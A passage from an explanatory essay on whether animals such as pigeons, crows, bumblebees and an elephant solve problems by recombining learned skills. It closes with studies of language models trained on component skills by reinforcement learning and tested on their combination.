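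He also planned to forecast people's behaviour a second or two ahead, in real time. This would have tested the theory much better, because nobody can adjust a forecast to fit behaviour that hasn't happened yet. He failed to get funding, and his laboratory work on the theory ended in the early 1990s. As of 2014, he knew of nobody else who had used the equations.

### Learning which actions go together

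Epstein's equations require a list of behaviours and their interactions as input. *Evolved to adapt* (Kolodny, Edelman and Lotem, 2015) instead models a learner that has to discover which actions follow which. The learner receives a stream of sequences, like those a young animal might see when watching experienced ones.

The learner stores each action as a point in a network. It links two actions when one follows the other, and strengthens the link each time this recurs. It treats two actions as similar if they tend to come before and after the same things. To produce a sequence, it begins at a starting point and follows links, usually the strong ones. At each step it has a set probability of swapping the chosen action for a similar one. For example, a rat that has learned to gnaw its food both on a secure branch and under a large rock might, when holding a pine cone, choose the rock instead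 of the branch.

The simulations represented actions as letters. An acceptable sequence had three letters, one from each of three groups, and the training set of 10,000 sequences omitted some acceptable ones. For example, the learner saw A followed by F, and F followed by I, but never A-F-I. Researchers test language models in much the same way, by withholding combinations from training. Each learner then produced 100,000 sequences.

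A learner that never swapped similar letters still produced A-F-I in nearly 1% of its output by joining two links it had learned. It could not produce sequences that needed a link it had never seen, such as G followed by K. A learner that swapped similar letters with a probability of 0.2 produced sequences with unseen links about 6.5% of the time. Neither learner produced an unacceptable sequence, but Kolodny and colleagues attributed this to the extreme simplicity of the task. A learner that inserted random letters instead produced both kinds of new sequence, but more than a quarter of its output was unacceptable.

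The most useful result is that heavy practice on a few links can make new sequences rarer, which Kolodny and colleagues call entrenchment. They changed the training so that 95% of steps followed a few favoured links, while each letter appeared about as often as before. The first learner's output of A-F-I fell about a hundredfold, to 0.01%. Storing frequent runs of actions as single units made entrenchment worse, because a learner that favours stored runs seldom breaks them up. In another task, though, the new sequences depended on treating a pair of letters as one unit, and learners succeeded only after training that included each pair in several contexts.

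This suggests an experiment that the pigeon researchers never ran. Two groups of animals could learn the same component skills to the same standard, one with a fixed routine and the other in varied settings. If entrenchment matters in animals, the second group should combine the skills more readily. Kolodny and colleagues tested only artificial sequences and decided in advance which counted as adaptive. Their learner generates sequences but has no goal, so some further process would have to select the one that gets the banana. They describe the model as a first approximation and note that its settings can accommodate existing explanations of why some animals innovate less, such as fear of new things. That makes those explanations more explicit, but it also makes the model harder to refute.

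### How value passes backward

Many useful sequences of behaviour bring food only at the end, so a theory of reward learning has to explain why an animal learns the early steps. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) explains this by conditioned reinforcement, in which a signal that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself. A dog that often hears a click before it gets food will learn to do things just to hear the click.

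Suppose an animal in situation S performs behaviour B and finds itself in a new situation, S′. Two stored values then change:

- Δv = a(u′ + w′ − v)
- Δw = b(u′ + w′ − w)

Here v is the learned value of doing B in S, and w is the learned value of being in S. The new situation has an inborn value u′ (high for eating, negative for pain) and a learned value w′. The symbol Δ means "change in", and a and b are learning rates. The animal chooses each behaviour with probability proportional to e^(βv), so it favours behaviours with high values but still explores. A larger β means less exploring.

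Suppose eating is worth 10, both learning rates are 0.5, and all learned values start at 0. The first time an open nut leads to eating, the learned value of an open nut rises to 5. The next time a hammer blow opens a nut, the situation before the blow and the striking itself each gain 2.5. With further repetitions, placing the nut on a stone also gains value, and then so does picking it up. Enquist and colleagues call this process chaining. Epstein's automatic chaining differs because it happens within a single performance and needs no change in stored values.

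The hard part is finding the reward for the first time. If each of four steps offers ten options and any mistake sends the animal back to the start, learning takes at least 10,000 attempts. Enquist and colleagues show that easier conditions can greatly speed up learning, using a simulation of a chimpanzee learning to crack nuts with stones. The task has five steps, and young chimpanzees try about 40 different actions on nuts and stones, so there are about 100 million possible sequences. The simulated chimpanzee occasionally stole an open nut from its mother, and most of its mistakes carried no penalty. It became proficient after about 1,500 attempts.

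The simulated learner's success appeared over only about 100 attempts, although the underlying values had been growing all along. An observer who arrived at that point could easily have mistaken slow learning for insight. Wild chimpanzees become proficient at between three and a half and five years old, and Enquist and colleagues point out that 1,500 attempts would take about four years at one a day. This is only a loose match, since they chose the learning rates and the daily figure is an illustration.

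But the nut-cracking model doesn't explain the pigeons' success. The simulated chimpanzee practises the whole sequence until value has spread back to its beginning. Epstein's birds had never pushed a box under a banana before the test, so no value could have passed from the banana to that push. To explain their first success, the model would need a rule for treating the test scene like a training scene. Enquist and colleagues acknowledge that animals must generalise in this way, and they include an appendix with a version of the model that works from sensory information.

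### Planning without imagining the future

Some animals choose a tool that they can use only later, which looks like planning. In one experiment, orangutans and bonobos chose among four objects, left the room, and came back an hour or 14 hours later to use their choice. In another, ravens chose a stone that worked an apparatus, or a bottle cap they could trade for food, and waited up to 17 hours to use it. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) ran 500 simulated animals through each procedure, using the same equations.

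From the first tests, the simulated animals preferred the useful object because it had gained value during training. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as the real ones had. Lind attributes this to the ravens' longer training and the time they spent handling the useless objects without reward. When he removed w from the model, the simulated animals did not learn to choose the tool, and the simulated ravens increasingly took a small treat instead.

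Lind kept the learning rates, the amount of exploration and the value of the main reward the same in every simulation, which limited how far he could tune the results. He still had to guess some inputs, such as how many unrewarded experiences the ravens had with the useless objects and how much they preferred the better food. The simulated ravens did worse with the stone than the real ones. The model matched the data worst in an experiment where apes got food for bringing back the tool without having to use it. The real apes did this only 2 times in 16, less often than the simulated apes. Lind notes that a larger penalty for the behaviour would narrow the gap, but that would mean adjusting the model after seeing the result. He also thinks the experiment is hard to interpret because the link between tool and food was unclear.

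The raven researchers define flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope", in areas where the animal has no inborn predisposition. Lind's program meets this definition, though it cannot imagine an outcome or compare two possible futures, so the definition may simply be too loose. Lind concludes that nobody can rule out associative learning in these two studies, and he says the model does not currently cover food-storing birds, such as scrub jays.

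### Does "functional generalisation" explain the push?

The first push towards the banana is still the hardest step to explain in the pigeon experiments. Maier had attributed such solutions to a sudden integration of past experiences. According to Epstein, the psychologist Clark Hull objected that this only restated, in new terms, the fact that the animal had solved the problem. The same objection could apply to functional generalisation, since "the bird treats the banana like the green spot" may only redescribe the push.

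The charge is only partly fair, because the idea does specify which experience matters. Epstein's two pilot birds pushed towards the banana only after they had earned food by pecking it. *Bringing Cognition and Creativity into the Behavioral Laboratory* (Epstein, 1986) extends the idea to a child who has pushed a chair to a table to reach a cookie jar. Epstein expects that the next day the child will be more likely to push the chair to reach a toy car than a roll of toilet paper, though the roll looks more like the jar. This prediction could be wrong, so the idea is more than a relabelling, but he offers it as an illustration and reports no experiment.

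The idea doesn't specify how similar two histories must be, or which behaviour will carry over. The bird had also earned food at the place where its food arrived, and the idea doesn't explain why it wouldn't push the box there. Kolodny and colleagues' similarity measure could help, since it calculates from past sequences how similarly two things are used. Someone could apply it to each bird's training record and predict, before the test, where the bird will push.

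Epstein later changed his explanation. In 2014 he attributed the direction of the push to a blend of pushing and turning towards the banana, and wrote that functional generalisation "might also be occurring". This is close to Miller's rival explanation, and Luciano's one bird that pushed away from the banana counts against it. Epstein did not need to change his equations, because they had never produced the direction of the push.

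He defends the theory partly on practical grounds. Each rule corresponds roughly to a process that researchers had already studied separately, and he says the theory helped him get pigeons to combine three and then four skills. Those successes are some evidence for the theory, since he had to choose the training before he saw the result, but they support his general principles more than the particular equations or constants. He also argues that even if the theory is wrong in its details, it is better to treat behaviour as continuous and changing than as a string of separate responses.

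Enquist and colleagues see an advantage in their chaining model's ability to reproduce animals' mistakes as well as their successes. They argue that mistakes are harder to predict because there is usually only one best way to behave but many ways to go wrong. They cite an experiment by Cronin in which pecking a red light led to a yellow light, then a blue one, then food. Pecking a green light led to blue, then yellow, then nothing. The pigeons chose green about 90% of the time. In the model, blue gains value because food follows it, and green brings blue sooner. The simulation reproduced the error on the assumption that a pigeon can't tell an early blue light from a late one. Cronin had already suggested this explanation, so the simulation's result wasn't an advance prediction, but a model that simply found the best option would have chosen red.

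Lind adds that theories of higher mental processes are harder to reject than his, because they are usually verbal and nobody can run them as a program. This is a good reason to prefer his model as a research tool, but it isn't evidence that ravens work the same way. The apes and ravens earned food for correct choices during most of the tests, so they could have learned the right choice as they went along. Lind recommends that future tests withhold the reward, so that an animal's choices reflect only what it had learned beforehand.

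## Animals whose past learning is only partly known

The best-known animal problem solvers were not raised for experiments. Köhler's apes had lived wild, most crows in these studies enter the aviary as adults, and zoo elephants have years of play and training behind them. Researchers can nearly always imagine a past that would explain such an animal's success, but this shows only that learning could have produced the solution. To show that it did, they have to change what the animal can learn before or during the test and find that the solution appears or disappears accordingly. Few famous cases meet that standard. A 2026 study of bumblebees comes closer than its publicity suggests.

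### Food on a string

A piece of meat hangs from a perch on a string. To get it, a bird has to reach down, pull up a length of string, step on it to keep it from slipping, and repeat this several times. Some crows and parrots succeed within seconds of first encountering the problem. The biologist Bernd Heinrich, who tested ravens, took such successes as evidence of insight, by which he meant that the bird tries out actions in its imagination and performs the one that would work.

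Some of the ravens' choices fit this idea. Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010) recount in *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling* that ravens didn't try to pull up items that were far too big. When two strings hung at a slant, they pulled the one tied to the food, even if the other was directly above it. But when the strings crossed, only one raven reliably chose correctly. Heinrich and Thomas Bugnyar also tried an arrangement in which the bird had to pull the string down to bring the food up. Only ravens with experience of ordinary string pulling solved it. Heinrich and Bugnyar thought the inexperienced ravens couldn't understand such a counter-intuitive method. Taylor and colleagues suggest that these ravens may never have noticed that pulling helped, because they had to look up to handle the string and down to see the meat.

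The same idea can explain ordinary string pulling. The bird's first pull may be no more than a tug at something attached to meat. The meat rises, and seeing it come closer acts as a small reward, so the bird pulls again. If the bird puts a foot on the string, the meat stays up, which rewards stepping on the string as well. A fast learner could get from the first tug to the meat in half a minute this way, and the sequence would look planned to an observer.

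Taylor and colleagues tested this by restricting the view. They caught twelve wild New Caledonian crows, a species that makes tools, and first gave four of them the ordinary problem. Three got the meat on their first trial and the other on its second, after working for between 6 and 37 seconds. The researchers then hung the string through a three-centimetre hole in a plywood platform. A crow could see the meat only by looking straight down the hole, which made it hard to judge whether the meat was coming closer. If the crows had already worked out the solution in imagination, the restricted view should have made little difference.

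| Group (four crows each) | Experience before the platform test | Crows that solved it | Performance over 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 10 trials of ordinary string pulling | 4 | Got the meat 2 to 9 times each |
| Naive | No string pulling | 1 | Succeeded first on trial 5, after 40 pulls in that trial, and got the meat 5 times |
| Mirror | No string pulling, but practice at finding food with a mirror | 2 | With a mirror showing the meat from the side, the two each got it 6 times |

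All four experienced crows became less efficient on the platform. With the ordinary string, they had followed about 96% of their pulls with a step. On the platform, they did so after only 56% of pulls and made ten times as many errors. They made errors in 63% of their attempts when they hadn't looked down the hole first, but in only 9% when they had. All four birds changed in the same direction, but the differences were not statistically significant by the usual threshold, which the test could not have reached with only four birds.

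The crows' trouble does not quite refute insight, because a person who knows exactly how to haul up a bucket may still do it worse without a good view of the rope. The platform changed the birds' footing as well as their view. The mirror group's results partly address the concern about footing, since those crows used the same platform and the two that succeeded were about as efficient as the experienced birds. But one of those two got the meat twice with its back to the mirror, and the other two crows in the group never succeeded. Taylor and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and ask for a larger sample.

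The crossed-string results are stronger evidence that the crows didn't understand how the string worked. Each crow had already completed 60 trials with strings. The crows chose the string tied to the meat 44% of the time when the two strings were the same colour and 55% of the time when the colours differed, and neither rate was reliably different from guessing. When the strings had different patterns, the crows chose correctly only 33% of the time, because they preferred the string hanging directly above the meat.

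If the feedback explanation is right, the crows learned the solution, but they may have put their skills together during the test, guided by the rising meat, whereas Epstein's pigeons already had theirs when it began. As Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't fully explain why only 6% of goldfinches and 35% of siskins solved the ordinary problem within an hour, since finches also learn from rewards. They suggest that crows and parrots, which have larger associative brain areas, more quickly connect what they do with what they see. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

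The experiment also did not establish where the crows' pulling and stepping came from. Eleven of the twelve were adults, and nobody knows what they had pulled at in the forest. The researchers had also left string tied between the perches for three days to get the birds used to it.

### Bumblebees and strings

Laboratory bumblebees have shorter and better-recorded lives. In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* (2016), Alem, Perry and colleagues taught bees that blue artificial flowers held sugar water. They then put a flower with a string attached under a low transparent table. None of 291 bees pulled the flower out in a first five-minute test. Most tried to reach it through the tabletop.

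The researchers gave 110 of the bees a second test, and two succeeded, each after about four minutes. Both were unusually exploratory and moved the string by accident while reaching for the flower. When the researchers instead began with the flower half exposed and moved it further under the table in stages, 23 of 40 bees learned to pull the string. This training took about five hours per successful bee.

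Watching a trained bee also helped. Of 25 bees that saw one pull the string ten times, 15 then succeeded themselves. But bees that hadn't learned to pull failed when the string was coiled and tugging it didn't immediately move the flower. This fits the feedback explanation for the crows.

The results of a test without the blue flower are less clear. When the string led only to a colourless cap of sugar water, 2 of 15 newly trained bees got the reward. Alem and colleagues found no bees in their videos that began to pull and then gave up, so the missing flower probably removed the bees' reason to start rather than the feedback that keeps them going. After more practice, 11 of the 15 got the reward without the flower.

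In this case there is good evidence that learning explained the solution, because the researchers supplied the experience and the success rate rose from almost zero to more than half. Bridges, Royka and Wilson (2024) report an even harder limit in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. Their bees had to open a box in two steps, and only the second step gave access to food. Bees without a trained demonstrator never opened it, even with up to 24 days to try. To train the demonstrators, the researchers had to put a temporary reward on the first step. A learner driven by reward should find it difficult to learn a useful first step that brings no reward itself.

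### An elephant and a cube

An elephant named Kandula is probably the closest match to Köhler's Sultan outside the apes. Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011), in *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, tested three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington. They hung bamboo branches baited with fruit from a cable, out of reach, and left sticks and a sturdy object in the yard. The object was a plastic cube about 60 centimetres high for Kandula, a seven-year-old male, and a metal tub of the same height for his mother Shanthi, aged 33, and for Ambika, aged 61.

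No elephant used a stick to get the food. The females reached for the fruit, but in 28 sessions they never moved the tub to get it. Kandula also failed for six sessions of about 20 minutes each. In the first session, he rolled the cube away from the food to a wall and stood on it briefly, without reaching for anything.

In the seventh session, he took the fruit from a branch within reach but couldn't pull the branch down. He walked away, came back a minute later, rolled the cube under the branch, put his front feet on it and pulled the branch off the cable. He didn't use the cube to get food again that session. The next day he used it nine times, including once to inspect a toy fixed to a tree and once to reach for blossom at the edge of the yard.

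He later fetched the cube from a passageway where he couldn't see it from the entrance. When the researchers took it away, he used a tractor tyre, and then a large ball. He also stacked blocks, though never high enough to reach the food. These later solutions suggest that he could apply the method widely. We can't infer from them how he first found it, because standing on the cube had already brought him food by then.

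The elephant's past experience could have supplied all the parts of his solution. Keepers had trained him to stand on the tub for examinations. Nobody had trained him to push objects, but people had seen him do it, and he had already played with the cube. The elephants had also stood on fixed objects to reach things. As far as anyone knew, he had never moved an object in order to stand on it and get food, but he could have done so unobserved during his seven years.

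Foerder and colleagues consider the objection that Kandula had already learned to stand on objects. They reply that moving the cube and then standing on it is a more complex sequence, which past training can't explain. That reply doesn't answer the deflationary argument, which is already based on the premise that the whole sequence is new.

The two females provide a better objection. Both had been trained to push large objects and to stand on the tub. During Shanthi's adolescence, people had also seen her move objects and stand on them to reach things several times. Judging by their known experience, she was better prepared than her son Kandula, yet he solved the problem and she didn't. Perhaps the tub was harder to move than the cube, or she was less interested in the food, or she had forgotten. Anyone who explains Kandula's success by his past needs some difference like these to explain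 Shanthi's failure, and nobody tested which of them mattered. Kandula may still have recombined old skills, but Foerder and colleagues' experiment gives no evidence that he did.

### A ball under a ceiling flower

In June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues published a bumblebee version of the box-and-banana problem in *Science*. Each bee entered a round chamber about 10 centimetres across and 3 centimetres high, too low for it to fly. A blue flower on the ceiling was just out of reach of a bee standing on the floor. The floor had four pits, one of them under the flower. A bee could reach the flower by rolling a small foam ball into that pit and climbing onto it.

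Prisco describes three groups of bees in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*. The first group learned that a flower held sugar water, with a ball lying nearby. The second had encountered the flower but never the ball, and the third had encountered neither. In the test, the ball covered the flower, and the bees had to push it off to drink. 75% of the first group succeeded, and none of the other bees did.

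It matters whether those bees had learned to move the ball, and published accounts disagree. In the University of Oulu's press release, *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, Bhambore says that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball". But the study's data record, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), lists an earlier interaction in which the bees "displaced the ball to access reward". Loukola told Prisco that the bees could learn that stage without understanding anything.

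So the bees had moved the ball for food. This is consistent with the narrower statement in the same press release that nobody had trained them to move it underneath the flower. The test was therefore much like a withheld combination. The bees had learned that the flower meant sugar and that moving the ball could get them to the sugar, and they now had to use the ball in a new way.

The zoologist Nichola Raihani argues in *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?* that success depended on a learned link between moving the ball and getting food, because bees without that training never solved the problem. But those bees had also never encountered a ball, so fear may have stopped them. Loukola says one reason for the early training is that bees have to get over their fear of new objects. A fourth group, familiar with both the flower and the ball but never rewarded for moving the ball, would separate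 the two explanations. If those bees solved the problem, Raihani would be wrong that success depended on the learned link.

Neither explanation accounts for the change of direction between training and test. During training, the bees got sugar by pushing the ball away from the flower, but in the test they had to bring it towards the flower. Repeating the rewarded movement would have taken the ball in the wrong direction. This makes the bees' task harder in one respect than that of the quick pigeons, which had practised pushing a box towards a target.

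The first experiment can't establish that the bees were aiming, though. Bumblebees roll balls without any reward, apparently in play, and each bee had up to 15 minutes. Suppose a bee rolled the ball at random, the ball was equally likely to settle in any of the four pits, and the bee could roll it out and try again. The probability of the ball landing in the right pit at least once in five tries would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. These numbers are only an illustration, but Loukola allows in Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026) that play and chance could explain this result.

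In the later experiments, therefore, the bee could not see the flower from the place where it found the ball. The table gives the results for bees that had the full training.

| Experiment | What the bee had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roll the ball into the pit under a visible flower and climb up | 75% succeeded |
| 2a | Find the flower behind a barrier, then bring the ball to it through a small opening | 16 of 22 succeeded |
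| 2b | Move the ball through several compartments; a control group had no flower | About 80%, if a figure that Michigan Public gives for a barrier test belongs here |
| 3 | Roll the ball into whichever of two hidden compartments held the flower | 23 of 30 chose correctly |

The count for the single barrier comes from Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly*, and the count for the hidden compartments from Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates*. If bees chose between the compartments at random, 23 or more out of 30 would choose correctly less than 0.3% of the time. Sixteen of the 23 went to the correct side without first trying the other. According to the data record, each bee took the object test only once, so the bees in the first experiment couldn't have improved through repeated tests.

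In the third experiment, the bees must have kept track of where the flower was, at least for a short time, because neither random rolling nor steering towards a visible flower can explain the results. They may have needed to remember it only very briefly, since a bee could look at the flower, return to the ball and set off in the right direction. The researchers counted how often each bee inspected the two compartments and recorded whether its last look before moving the ball was towards the flower's side.

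Even so, the bees may not have understood what the ball was for. Neal Miller's rival explanation of the pigeons' pushes could apply here too. A bee that has learned both to seek the flower and to move the ball might do both at once and take the ball along. Hiding the flower doesn't rule this out, because a bee can be drawn towards a place it remembers. In the third experiment, a bee succeeded if the ball entered the correct compartment, whether or not the bee climbed onto it.

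A simple control would be to put the flower on the floor of the hidden compartment, where the bee can reach it without the ball. The bee should then leave the ball behind if it moves it because it needs a step, but bring it anyway if it is merely combining two attractions. In Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*, Bhambore proposes a different test, giving bees a choice between a useful object and a useless one, which is close to the two-box test that Cook and Fowler's pigeons mostly failed.

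Bhambore also says in the press release that successful bees moved the ball more directly. This is weak evidence that the bees had a goal, because bees that happen to take a direct route are more likely to succeed. The comparison in Experiment 2b with bees that had no flower is better suited to ruling out play. If bees move the ball through several compartments only when there is a flower at the end, the flower must be part of the reason they move it.

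Lars Chittka, a bee researcher who worked on the 2016 string study but not on this one, is more convinced. He compares the bees to a person who sees a lamp that needs a new bulb, goes to another room for a ladder and brings it back. The comparison shows how hard the hidden-flower tests were, but it depends on the disputed claim that the bee fetches the ball *because* it needs to be higher. Bhambore told Scientific American that a few bees hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from the flower without using the ball. The researchers couldn't count this as a success.

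The ball study's results are compatible with those of the string study, in which none of 291 bees succeeded at first. In both studies, bees that knew only about the flower failed. The successful bees in the ball study had also practised moving an object to get food. Pulling a string and rolling a ball are too different for the comparison to prove that this practice explains their success, but it is consistent with Raihani's argument.

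The ball study gives some evidence that prior learning contributed, because the researchers varied the bees' experience and only one group succeeded. No one has such evidence for Kandula. The researchers haven't shown which part of the successful group's experience the bees needed, or whether that experience is enough to explain why they brought the ball to the flower. It is still reasonable to claim that bees can solve this problem without training on the full solution, but not that they had no relevant training.

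### Crows that build a longer tool

The feedback explanation works for string pulling because every good pull brings the food visibly closer, but it works much less well when the first useful step brings the food no closer. In *Compound Tool Construction by New Caledonian Crows* (2018), Auguste von Bayern and colleagues gave eight crows pieces that were too short to reach some food but could fit together into a longer tool. Four of the crows joined pieces and used the result, without being trained to assemble them. Whether they joined pieces depended on where the food was. One crow went on to make tools from three and four pieces.

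The crows' joining of pieces is one of the hardest results for the deflationary argument to explain. Joining two pieces doesn't move the food, so nothing the crow sees at that moment rewards it as rising meat might. Play doesn't easily explain why the crows joined pieces when the food was too far away for a single one, though it could produce an accidental join.

A sceptic could still explain this behaviour by past learning. New Caledonian crows habitually push sticks into holes to get food, so pushing one piece into another may be a small change to a familiar act. Once the pieces are together, the crow is holding a long stick, which it already knows how to use. Automatic chaining is a fairly convincing explanation for this second step. The explanation for the first step is less convincing, because the crow has to turn from the food to the spare piece at the right moment, and a general habit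 of pushing things into holes doesn't predict when that will happen.

So far, this account shows only that learning could explain how the crows build the tool. To support it, its defenders would have to raise some crows with plenty of practice at fitting objects together and others with none, then show that only the first group builds the tool. If the crows without practice also built it, the defenders would have to name a different component skill before the next test. Their success still wouldn't show that these crows had pictured the finished tool in advance. To show that, researchers would have to find a case in which a crow that imagined the tool would act differently from one that chained old habits together.

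## Language models trained on separate skills and tested on their combination

Raising crows with and without the relevant practice would be slow and expensive, but the equivalent experiment on a small language model can take less than a day. Researchers copy the model, train each copy on different component skills but not on their combination, and give every copy the same test. They have mostly used this design to try to settle an argument about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do.

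### Many answers to one question

A language model generates text partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the answers are independent and each is correct with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. Reinforcement learning then raises its chance on one to 60% but lowers its chance on the other to zero. The table gives the average pass@k over both problems.

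| Answers sampled (k) | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 50% |

When each model gives one answer, the trained model looks six times as good as the original. With 14 or more answers, the original does better because it still occasionally solves the problem that the trained model can no longer solve.

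Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in real models. On mathematics problems, they compared base models, which had only been pretrained, with reinforcement-trained versions of the same models. The trained versions did better with a single answer, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of answers. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable settings) was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. In another comparison, the trained model began nearly 30 points ahead but ended up behind.

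A model given many attempts could reach the right answer by guessing. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time, but 1,024 blind guesses include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. In one set of school problems, the base model had solved 25 that it usually got wrong, and it had reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of them. The crossover also appeared in programming, where guessed code is very unlikely to pass every test.

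Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning ability. In their view, it makes a model more likely to produce some solutions that the base model could already produce, and causes it to lose others. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new ways of reasoning.

This is good evidence about the models and benchmarks tested, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the base models could already solve most of these problems given enough attempts. That left little for the training to add.

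### Teaching f and g, then f(g(x))

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) made that objection in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* and built a task with more room for improvement. The task uses 25 small functions that change a string of letters, with meaningless names such as "func_16". For example, if g is the function that removes vowels and f is the one that doubles every character, then g turns "tiger" into "tgr", and f(g("tiger")) is "ttggrr".

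The researchers first taught the functions one at a time to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. They gave it problems that included the function's definition and collected its correct answers. Then they deleted the definitions and trained the model on the remaining problems and answers, so that it had to memorize what each function, such as func_16, does.

Next they split the functions into two sets. They used reinforcement learning to train the model on pairs from one set, such as f(g(x)), hiding the definitions and rewarding only the correct final string. They then tested it on functions from the other set, nested up to six deep. The model had therefore practised combining functions, but never the ones in the test.

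Accuracy on three nested functions rose from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%. Another copy of the model, given the same kind of reinforcement learning on single functions only, reached about 90% on those but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on deeper nesting. So more training on single functions did not teach the model to combine them.

Supervised training on the same pairs did little better. Yuan and colleagues used rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. This improved accuracy on three nested functions by less than one percentage point, even when they repeated the process with fresh answers.

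The model's mistakes suggest that reinforcement learning on pairs taught it to work through nested functions in order, whichever functions they were. Yuan and colleagues used another language model to sort the answers to the three-function problems. Before training on pairs, the model usually ignored the nesting, for example by explaining one function and stopping, or it misread the order. After reinforcement learning on pairs, it never ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was getting an individual function wrong.

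That would explain why the training also helped with Countdown, a different task in which the solver has to reach a target using given numbers, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved about 17% of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on a mix of single and paired string functions raised this to 35%, though it included no Countdown problems. Training on single functions alone raised it only to about 20%. A model with the string training but no basic Countdown training failed completely, so the habit of combining didn't help without the component skills.

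Even when a model has the right component skills, some combinations are harder than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown with reinforcement learning and tracked the structure of each solution. The models handled larger sets of numbers than those used in training, as well as new solution structures. They learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before lopsided ones, and continued to struggle when most of the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

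Yuan and colleagues also answered Yue and colleagues using pass@k, the measure Yue and colleagues had used. On single functions and pairs, the untrained model caught up as the number of samples grew, as in the earlier study. On five nested functions, the trained model's lead instead grew from 4 percentage points with one sample to about 25 with 1,024. By this measure, reinforcement learning had extended what the model could do.

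The two findings are compatible. Suppose a model handles each function in a nest correctly 10% of the time. It solves one pair in 100, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen its successes. But it solves only one five-function problem in 100,000, so even 1,024 attempts give it about a 1% chance. If practice on pairs raises its success on each function to 90%, it will solve 81% of pairs and 59% of five-function problems. Training has then made the model better at pairs, which it already solved occasionally, and has also enabled it to solve deeper problems. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which real errors aren't, but Yuan and colleagues' starting model did already solve many pairs when it had enough attempts.

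Llama's training also withheld the combination less thoroughly than the pigeons' training did. Its pretraining almost certainly included code with nested functions, so the model probably already knew something about nesting. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, an ICML paper, avoids this problem by using a model pretrained only on known chains of symbol-rewriting steps. Reinforcement learning enabled this model to solve new problems that the original rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first, but its gains then levelled off, which agrees with Yuan and colleagues' comparison.

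Supervised training can teach combination. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, trained a model to write chains of text-processing commands. They had it write each command separately, joined the results automatically, and trained it on the joined chains. After training on chains of two to four commands, the model also improved on chains of five and six, without any reinforcement learning. Rejection fine-tuning on one string task is a narrow basis for concluding that supervised training can't teach combination.

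### Models that learned the parts and failed the whole

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed a procedure closer to the pigeon experiments, because they rewarded each skill separately and never their combination. They used reinforcement learning to teach pairs of mathematical skills to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, and then tested it on problems that needed both skills.

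Training improved the separate skills a lot. In one pairing, accuracy on rotating polygons started at 13% and rose by nearly 70 percentage points, and accuracy on matching patterns rose from 6% to 22%. On most problems that combined two skills, accuracy rose by about six points at best, and on some it didn't rise at all. The two most successful pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and these gains shrank when the researchers replaced either skill with a similar one.

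Some of these failures may have come from weak component skills, since the model matched patterns correctly only 22% of the time. The combined problems also required more than applying one skill after the other. In one example, the model learned to find the greatest common factor of two whole numbers and the real roots of a polynomial. It then had to find the greatest common factor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so comparing the two polynomials' real roots would miss it. The solver also needs to recognize that polynomials can share factors much as whole numbers do. Qwen's pretraining quite possibly covered that idea, but Sun and colleagues' training did not.

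Yuan and colleagues suggest another reason for the failures, which is that this training never rewarded combining skills. The copy of their model trained only on single functions supports this, since it also learned the individual functions but failed when they were nested more deeply. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on individual skills may not be enough for the combination, although training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

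Sun and colleagues also found that practice can make a model less flexible. They trained it on problems that a familiar method solves, then tested it on similar-looking problems that need a different one. Accuracy on the test problems usually stayed near zero. When the task was finding the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell from 70% before training to 40% afterwards. This resembles the entrenchment in Kolodny and colleagues' simulations, where heavy practice on a few links made new sequences rarer.

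In June 2026, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman challenged Yuan and colleagues more directly in *Select and Improve*. They worked with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic that wraps round after ten, as a clock does after twelve. They replaced the digits with scrambled symbols so that the model couldn't rely on ordinary sums. In some problems the model was given a starting number and had to find the result of several steps, while in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number.

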